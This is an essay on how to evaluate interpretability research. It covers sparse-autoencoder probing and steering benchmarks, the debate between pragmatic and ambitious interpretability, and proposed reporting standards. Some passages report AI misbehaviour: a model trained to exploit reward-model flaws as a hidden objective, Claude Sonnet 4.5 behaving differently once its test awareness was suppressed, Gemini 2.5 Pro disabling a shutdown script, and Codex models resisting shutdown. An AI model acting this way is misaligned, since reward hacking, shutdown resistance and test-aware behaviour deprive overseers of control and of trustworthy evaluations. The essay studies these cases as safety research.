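SAE researchers had good reason to expect success at prediction, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful units should be harder to mislead with accidental patterns in its training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page. For each task they chose the 16 or 128 units whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. Some comparisons used scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test examples unlike the training ones.

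The main question was whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods would improve a researcher's results. The researcher would pick whichever method did best on validation data, then measure it on separate test data. With plenty of clean data, adding this option slightly lowered the average result. It didn't help overall in the harder conditions either. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

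An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible reason. When they used each unit's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last word, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole text. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

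At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these. Probes that used five or more SAE units did nearly as well on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. The SAEs helped the team notice that formatting, such as closing brackets, predicted the correct answers in the training data.

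Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that this experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose a model correctly. Marks expects that even with a perfect decomposition, probes limited to a few units might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. Another reader added that a model's concept may differ slightly from the human one. If a unit stands for something that correlates at 0.98 with "harmful intent", a probe trained on human labels should outperform the unit, even though the unit describes the model more accurately. This reader thought predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

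These are good reasons not to conclude from the probing results that the units are wrong. But for an operator who wants to block harmful requests, the ordinary probe is still cheaper and better.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in text and of making two Gemma models express them. An SAE steers a model by adding a multiple of a unit's direction *w* to the activations:

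*h′ = h + αw*

A language model then gives the output 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on anything makes the whole score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
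|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did worse than simple methods at both detection and steering, but much of the detection problem came from the descriptions used to choose units. When Wu and colleagues chose units using labelled examples instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was even worse than the SAEs at steering.

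In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE units with a supervised procedure, and SAEs came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. This suggests the earlier comparison underestimated SAEs, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' results. Supervision also gives up some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that nobody had to say in advance what to look for. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that having very few active units may not be crucial for steering, which challenges the view that sparsity is what makes the units meaningful.

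### Finding a hidden objective

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test at Anthropic. The organisers taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began exploiting other flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit.

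Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective, using SAEs among other techniques. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* (2025) compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which two daughters tell their father what he wants to hear because they know he is judging their love. The teams had to work out what to look for, whereas probing and steering start with a named concept.

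The SAEs' contribution is harder to judge. Marks, who worked on the audit, later said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was a good baseline in the same game. The auditors had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, which an auditor of a real model might not have. A strange trait that a model was narrowly trained to have may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others could compare auditing techniques on it.

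### The pragmatic programme

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. The harmful-request experiment contributed to the decision but wasn't enough on its own. Other groups had also found that SAEs did badly at probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and most of the successes came from rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. They still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious behaviour, but doubted that the units were a model's "true concepts", or even that such concepts existed.

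By December the team had turned this into a general approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends starting with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from noticing that they are being tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. Nanda says the team learned little in early 2024 while improving SAE reconstruction, and much more once it asked what SAEs were good for.

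Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran, which didn't require explaining how Sonnet recognises a test. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, if the difference also carried something related to misalignment, though DeepMind's team doubts this.

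Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. DeepMind's team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to investigate why it sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. In another group's tests, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation for Gemini may not apply to other models.

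### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. He compares current methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which gives a patchy and possibly misleading picture, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding should also stay useful for longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break it. A method that merely seems to work could stop working without warning.

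Gao argues that this programme does have ways to measure progress. One test replaces a unit's real activations with ones that another model predicts from the unit's description, then checks whether the network still performs well. This is stricter than scoring the description alone, because the network has to run on only what the description captures. A second test applies causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to a whole circuit. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker ones and can tighten them over time.

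As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits in weight-sparse models with the circuit for names in GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 circuit needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the newer circuits do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models to be easy to interpret.

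DeepMind's team doesn't want this work to stop, and supports complex methods that beat simple ones on an important task. The two sides mainly disagree about how researchers should spend their time while nobody knows whether complete understanding is possible.

### Objections to both programmes

Researchers can end up optimizing for a proxy task instead of the goal it stands for. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team recommends checking regularly whether a proxy still tracks the real goal, though this may be hardest to check for the dangers that researchers understand least.

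Another objection is that the pragmatic approach may discourage the research into understanding models that it relies on. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and if researchers have to beat prompting on every task, they may drop a project that teaches them something but doesn't improve a score. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how people would use their theories. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Nanda suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has produced something that can pass an objective test.

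Marks thinks the pragmatists have often chosen the wrong tasks. Interpretability should have the greatest advantage when researchers can't collect data that separates the behaviour they want from the one they don't. For example, it may be hard to distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks people believe. Marks and colleagues used SAEs to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of people's biographies without using gender labels. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concedes that this makes the original success less impressive, but still thinks the approach could work on problems where no such shortcut exists.

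Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raises a more basic objection to the ambitious programme. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Its weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary might cover the common cases, but the danger often lies in the unusual ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models as meteorologists study weather, by looking for higher-level patterns instead of following every molecule.

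Like Rudin's argument, this one is weaker against an account of a single behaviour, such as closing a bracket, because most of those terabytes concern other things. Gao could also accept a long explanation that people consult in parts, as they do with the source code of a large program. But readers would then need some assurance that the parts they haven't read couldn't change the answer. Backup heads and layers that compensate for each other make this hard to establish even in small models.

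Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from mechanistic interpretability as roughly nonexistent, and cite DeepMind's decision as evidence. At one point they report that DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but DeepMind's announcement was about SAEs.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote *AxBench*, is more hopeful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that people designed neural networks and can inspect them completely, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, which biologists still try to understand. It also lists practical gains. In 2013, researchers used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

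Potts nevertheless had no clear success in safety to report in August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit for either step. If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the short term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 result, later that year, came close to what Potts was asking for, although its method was about as simple as an activation-based method can be.

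### When success is evidence of truth

Philosophers had already separated an explanation's usefulness from its truth. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines what the person is asking and which facts are relevant. In his view, a theory's ability to answer such questions is a reason to use it, but not an additional reason to believe it is true. In 2019 Andrés Páez applied a pragmatic view to explainable AI, arguing that researchers should aim to help people understand a model, and that insisting on strictly true explanations is hopeless for many models. A simpler model that approximates the original may be good enough, depending on who needs it and why.

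Nanda's pragmatism is different, despite the name. Nanda wants objective tasks partly because researchers easily fool themselves, so passing one is meant to show that an insight is true as well as useful. Van Fraassen's warning applies here only in part, because some successes are good evidence of truth. How good depends on how likely the success would have been anyway:

*strength of evidence = P(success if the explanation is true) / P(success if it is false)*

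Gao and colleagues' account of how a weight-sparse model closes brackets correctly predicted a mistake that few people would otherwise have expected, which is strong evidence for the account. A high average description score is almost no evidence that an SAE explains a model, since SAEs trained on random networks can score about as well. In *AxBench*, prompting was the best steering method, but prompting involves no claim about a model's internals, so its success can't confirm one.

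The same success can also support one claim much better than another. The teams in Anthropic's audit identified a particular objective that the organisers had planted, which they were unlikely to do by luck. This is strong evidence that they described the objective correctly, but weak evidence that SAE units are the model's real parts, because an auditor could have reached the same answer by searching the training documents.

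Failure on a practical task refutes an explanation only if the explanation implied success. Kantamneni and colleagues studied an SAE unit that a language model had described as responding to "mentions of living rooms". The unit detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but the figure fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French, and the unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description implied that the unit would work in any language, so this failure shows that the description was wrong. The failure of SAE probes on new jailbreaks doesn't refute the units in the same way, because nobody had shown that probes built from a model's real concepts would have done better.

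## What a shared vocabulary for evaluation would have to include

Readers can weigh a successful experiment only if they know which claim it was meant to test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to classify their work in common terms and to match each claim to the kind of evaluation behind it. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that saliency and single-neuron research relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable claims. Several groups have since made more detailed proposals, which only partly overlap.

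### Naming the question

Joshi and colleagues want every study to name its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to measure, and to place it on one of Pearl's three levels. Let *h* be the activations at "good" in "The film was not good", *h′* some other set of activations, and *y* the label. The three kinds of question are:

- association: does *p(y | h)* differ from *p(y)*?
- intervention: does *p(y | do(h := h′))* differ from *p(y)*?
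- counterfactual: in this particular run, what would *y* have been if *h* had been *h′*?

The *do* means that a researcher sets the activations to *h′* instead of waiting for them to occur. This matters when something earlier in the network affects both *h* and the label. Suppose an early unit is 1 for half of all reviews, and the network copies its value to *h* and, by a separate route, to the "Negative" output. Whenever *h* is 1, the model answers "Negative", so a probe on *h* would predict the answer perfectly. But if a researcher sets *h* to 1 on every review, the model still answers "Negative" only half the time.

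A study should also specify its intervention class, meaning the changes researchers make to the model, and its equivalence class, meaning the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. How narrow the equivalence class must be depends on what the explanation will be used for. For a yes-or-no classifier, Joshi and colleagues think recovering the model's variables in any linear mixture that keeps the two answers separable is enough. Steering requires separating a concept's directions from those of other concepts, and editing knowledge requires recovering individual variables.

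They applied the three levels to 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals. In roughly half, the wording could suggest a higher level than the experiment had reached. For example, researchers who had intervened by patching some activations wrote that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the" circuit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a scheme that combines a set of questions, a set of allowed explanations and a measure of error. Under this scheme, three familiar scores are versions of the same calculation.

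| Score | Questions | Allowed explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with this activation? | Linear maps from activations to labels | Share of wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit? | Parts of the network | Difference from the full network's output |
| Interchange accuracy | What is the output after this swap? | Matches between an algorithm's variables and parts of the network | Share of wrong predictions |

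Nobody could rank the 94% interchange accuracy for Geiger and colleagues' small network, the 97% for a good grammar probe, and the 87% for GPT-2's name circuit, because they measure different things.

The paper's scheme requires researchers to disclose which questions they chose, though it doesn't prevent them from choosing questions that favour the explanation they prefer. They should also report how much error remains in the best explanation among those they allowed, which would show, for instance, whether an account limited to attention heads could have worked. They don't have to write out the formulas, but they should be able to give the three ingredients if asked. The scheme doesn't cover exploratory work or studies of what people understand.

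### Choosing between explanations that fit

Two teams studied how the same model performed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that researchers need principled reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They collect explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which they take to be signs that an explanation is true, and consider three of them the most important for choosing between valid explanations.

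Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had seen when the explanation was proposed. The account of how a weight-sparse model closes brackets did well by this measure because it correctly predicted a mistake the model makes on long lists.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its fit by more than the edit adds in complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that sparse autoencoders do badly by this standard, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more active units.

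People measure simplicity in different ways. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 5 active units from a dictionary of 73,728, and another needs 6 from a dictionary of 2,304. The first description is simpler if we count active units. But specifying each unit takes about 16.2 bits with the larger dictionary and 11.2 with the smaller, so listing the active units takes about 81 bits in the first description and 67 in the second, which makes the second simpler if we count bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count bits, partly because this gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

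They also value explanations that connect several observations:

*co-explanation = log₂ P(all observations) − Σ log₂ P(each observation)*

Suppose an explanation implies that a model can handle negation in both of two sentences or in neither, but doesn't settle which. Each correct label then has a probability of 0.5, and so does getting both right. If the labels were independent, the probability of getting both right would be 0.25, so the explanation gains log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research is weak on this virtue because people usually study one circuit at a time.

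Ayonrinde and Jaburi find the most promise in compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some figure. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy, a proof that takes less computation to check, or both. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models. Explanatory virtues can also conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no fixed weights for trading one against another.

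Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, have a shorter list: claims about models should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that interpretability can find faults that ordinary benchmarks miss. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish word "el" might respond to doctors or to men. Both readings would fit any number of similar sentences, and only a prediction about a different kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor, could tell them apart. The difference matters because only the "doctor" reading implies that the model is guessing a person's gender from their job.

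Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods on these three standards, and none clearly meets them all. Probing fully meets only reproducibility, and concept bottlenecks fully meet only falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention fails on all three. But one probing study can be far more rigorous than another, so the standards are more useful for judging particular claims than whole families of methods.

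Barez and colleagues propose the most detailed scorecard, with five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores given to components match the effects of intervening on them
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the components account for
- stability: whether the result survives a new random seed, other settings or a paraphrase
- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
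- human interpretability: whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it

For necessity and sufficiency they use:

*necessity = 1 − (performance with the components ablated) / (normal performance)*

*sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (normal performance)*

In the two-unit network that outputs max(a, b), with both units at 1, the circuit {a} has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Together, these scores show that the network has a backup for a, which neither score shows alone. But {b} gets the same scores, so the scorecard gives no basis for choosing between the two circuits. None of the five dimensions directly addresses which other explanations would have scored as well.

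Barez and colleagues say that a strong method should do well on all five dimensions. That seems too demanding for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a probe only has to predict. They accept that other formulas could be reasonable, that thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that testing everything may take too many resources in large studies.

### The person the explanation is for

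Most of these proposals would let a researcher finish an evaluation without deciding who needs the explanation. Barez and colleagues do include tests on people, and they note that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in other fields, or the reverse. A single score for human interpretability would not show which group understood the explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues start with the audience. They want a paper to state what it explains and to whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim, describe a real application, and evaluate the explanation in the setting where people will use it. They also treat computed properties such as sparsity and stability as hypotheses about what helps with a task, not as good in themselves.

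A researcher could satisfy all five points on this checklist without looking for a second explanation that fits equally well. Skipping that search might do little harm in a study of loan officers, but it might do more when a developer is trying to disable a behaviour.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines interpretability through symmetries, which are changes that should leave certain properties of a model unaltered. Under this definition, once people have fixed their premises, they can determine formally how interpretable a model is, without a user study. Claims about whether people can predict or change the model's behaviour still need user studies. Separating these two kinds of claim is sensible, provided nobody presents the formal result as evidence that people understand the model.

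### What benchmarks can compare

Researchers can already compare some methods on a common scale. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include arithmetic, name completion and school science questions.

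In the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues found that people were using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Let *m* be the margin in favour of the correct answer:

*f = [m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]*

Some researchers wanted the parts that help the model succeed, so a larger *f* was better. Others wanted every part that affects the answer, including those that make it worse, so the best *f* was 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores averaged over circuits of many sizes, the performance ratio (the average of *f*) and the model distance (the average of |1 − *f*|).

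A circuit with twice the model's margin has an *f* of 2, which is excellent by the performance ratio but poor by the model distance. The same choice comes up with negation. Zhou and colleagues found later attention that promotes the wrong answer, and a circuit without it would probably handle negation better than Llama does. That is a reason to leave this attention out of a circuit meant to show what helps, but not out of one meant to describe Llama.

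Arad and colleagues report an example from the 2025 contest that used this benchmark. One entry, which combined several circuit-finding methods, had a performance ratio of 2.43 and a model distance of 0.03 on GPT-2's name task, both among the best results. But if *f* averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits, each suited to one goal. Overall, this entry did best on the performance ratio, while another team, which filtered out connections with inconsistent effects, did especially well on model distance. Only three teams entered the circuit track.

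A method can have a good model distance without having found the right parts. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task, then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. Patching connections one at a time had the best model distance of any method on the same task in GPT-2 (0.02), but on the known circuit it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for randomly chosen importance scores. They used fewer examples for patching because it is slow, which may explain the poor result. Across tasks, the best method on average was a faster approximation of patching that uses the averaging step from Integrated Gradients.

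In the variable track, researchers name a variable that a model might compute, choose part of its activations, and swap that part between inputs. The score is the percentage of swaps with the expected effect. These are the results for science questions in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What researchers swapped | Letter of the answer | Position of the answer |
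|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 88 (94) | 76 (88) |
| Selected neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder units | 70 (89) | 54 (70) |
| The whole activation vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) |

Distributed alignment search scores highest on average, but at the best layer for the answer's letter it ranks third, behind swapping the entire vector. That swap works perfectly because it transfers the answer along with everything else in the vector, so it shows where the answer is but not which part of the vector represents it.

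Mueller and colleagues conclude that distributed alignment search works best and that sparse autoencoder units are no better than neurons. They say the first result is unsurprising because distributed alignment search was the only method that used the variable to learn its directions, and it learned them by maximising the same kind of score used to evaluate it. Geiger, who co-led the benchmark, also helped invent the method. The comparison between sparse autoencoder units and neurons is fairer, since researchers selected both with the same labelled data. But, like the earlier probing and steering tests, it starts from something people have already named.

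A low score can be ambiguous too. Every method did badly at finding a "carry the one" variable for addition, with results at chance for Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a non-linear way that these methods can't detect.

A rival proposal would drop the question of mechanism. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* points out that doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work, and proposes ranking all methods by how well they predict a model's behaviour in four increasingly difficult settings. In a pilot on a version of Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe fell to chance on unfamiliar data, with an error of 0.501, while predictions based on the model's behaviour had an error of 0.104. This would be a good test for choosing a monitor, but a method could rank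 first without identifying the mechanism, which many circuit researchers want to know.

### Eight things a study should report

Mueller and colleagues observe that a benchmark is itself a claim about what should matter to a field. A reporting form is less ambitious, because people can fill it in without agreeing on which answers are best. Eight entries seem hard to do without:

- **Object explained.** This could be one output, the activations at a layer, a class of outputs or a path through the network.
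- **Claim.** The author names the quantity measured and says whether the claim is about association, intervention or a single counterfactual.
- **Inputs covered.** The author lists the inputs tested, since a result may not hold on others, as with GPT-2's negation heads.
- **Intervention.** This includes what the researchers changed and what they put in its place. "None" is an acceptable entry.
- **Null model and baseline.** A baseline here is a simpler method that might do as well, not the reference input of saliency research, which belongs under the claim.
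- **Rivals not excluded.** Without this entry, someone could report {a} as the circuit for max(a, b) and never mention {b}.
- **Share left unexplained.** Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.
- **Audience and use.** The author says who needs the explanation and what for.

Falsifiability, stability across random seeds, and simplicity are popular criteria, but they don't need separate entries. A claim that meets the first four requirements is already specific enough to refute. If a result changes with the random seed, the results from other seeds belong among the rival explanations. Simplicity is one possible reason for choosing between rivals, and how much of it an explanation needs depends on the audience.

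### The film review on one form

Here is the form for the four answers about "The film was not good". The word and concept scores are the made-up ones from the original example. The probe and circuit entries draw on work by Tigges and colleagues on GPT-2 Small and by Zhou and colleagues on Llama and Mistral. The null models and baselines are suitable choices, but these researchers did not use all of them.

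| | Word scores | Probe | Concept score | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object explained | The margin for "Negative" on this sentence | Activations at the negated word, layer by layer | The "Negative" score across negative reviews | The path from "not" to the output |
| Claim | "Not" adds 4 points, "good" −1.5 and the rest 0.5, compared with a blank input | The sentiment a probe reads there flips in later layers | A small push towards negation raises the score in 80% of reviews | Attention copies "not" to the negated word, and later attention carries the combined meaning to the end |
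| Inputs covered | This sentence | 27 negated words in short sentences | Negative reviews, with the user's examples of negation | Prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" |
| Intervention | None, if the scores come from gradients | None | None; the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change | Patching and ablation |
| Null model and baseline | A network with random weights; deleting each word in turn | A network with random weights; a probe on the starting word vectors | Directions from random sentences; counting words such as "not" | Random sets of components of the same size; a circuit without the negation step |
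| Rivals not excluded | "Not" reverses "good", or counts as negative by itself | The model uses the flipped reading, or ignores it | The direction represents negation, or something that often accompanies it | Other paths carry the same information |
| Share left unexplained | None of the margin, but all of the steps | How the flip happens and whether it affects the label | The size of the effect, and any single review | Unmarked negation such as "seldom", and much of what decides the final answer |
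| Audience and use | Someone checking which words a label depended on | A researcher looking for where negation takes effect | An auditor with no training in machine learning | A researcher predicting or repairing mistakes with negation |

Comparing the first two rows resolves some apparent conflicts. The word scores show "good" pushing the label towards "Positive", while a probe would probably find a negative reading at "good" in the later layers. Both can be right, because the scores are for the word in the input, while the probe reads activations that by then also contain information about "not".

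The layer numbers don't conflict either, because those for the probe come from GPT-2 Small and those for the circuit come from Llama, which has a different number of layers.

Two claims conflict when they predict different results for the same experiment. Suppose someone concludes from the word scores that "not" counts as a negative word, while a circuit researcher thinks it changes the meaning of the word it modifies. The researcher can test the two claims with "The film was not bad". If "not" is negative by itself, it should push this label towards "Negative" too, but if it reverses "bad", it should push the label towards "Positive".

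The concept score can lead to a similar conflict. A score of 0.5 is compatible with the circuit, since even a model that handles negation perfectly could produce it. But the conclusion that negation does not affect the label contradicts the circuit. Changing "not" to "very" in a few reviews would be enough to test that conclusion.

Circuit researchers can also contradict each other. If someone claimed that "not" and the negated word first interact at the final position in Llama, on the prompts Zhou and colleagues used, that claim and Zhou and colleagues' account couldn't both be right. Patching only the activations at the negated word would help decide between them.

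The form also shows that neither the probe study nor the circuit study used the film sentence, so applying their results to it is a prediction, even if it seems natural.

### Reasons to resist a common form

Terms such as "estimand" and "intervention" come from causal inference, and a form built on them could make other research look unfinished. For example, Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but a linguist who writes that a layer encodes part of speech may mean only that it can be decoded from that layer with a probe. They accept that such verbs may reflect a discipline's conventions, which is why they call the gaps they counted potential ones. Some of those gaps could therefore be differences in how fields use the same words.

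Evaluators have reason to ask for a claim in plain words before assigning it one of Pearl's levels, and not to treat those levels as grades. For example, an operator who wants an alarm that takes little compute is asking a question about association, and a well-tested probe is a complete answer to it.

A common form could also settle the field's terms too early. Circuit researchers still don't agree on what a feature is, and people may need new words for what networks represent. Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection to defining interpretability through symmetries that people find natural: researchers could overlook structure that is important to how the model works but doesn't fit those symmetries. Requiring researchers to state claims in existing terms carries the same risk.

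Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have no sign of progress as clear as the rising accuracy that deep learning researchers could see in their models. This is their reply to the view that explainability is too young for foundations and that standards will emerge from trying things out, as they did in deep learning. They don't want to stop work on new methods, and they oppose a single universal benchmark because tasks and users differ too much.

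Their reply is convincing for methods that claim to help someone, but less so for exploratory work. The teams that found a hidden objective in Anthropic's audit couldn't have said at the start what they would be explaining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work, and a common form should also exempt it until the researchers have a claim to test.

Benchmarks are more likely than a reporting form to freeze the field, because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed set of tasks. Mueller and colleagues included two tasks partly because circuit researchers had hardly studied them, and they intend to keep updating the benchmark. A form doesn't rank methods, but researchers can still fill it in carelessly. A reader would learn very little from "Audience: developers" unless some developers had tried the explanation, and only about one in nine of the papers that Moshkovitz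 and colleagues surveyed included a user study.
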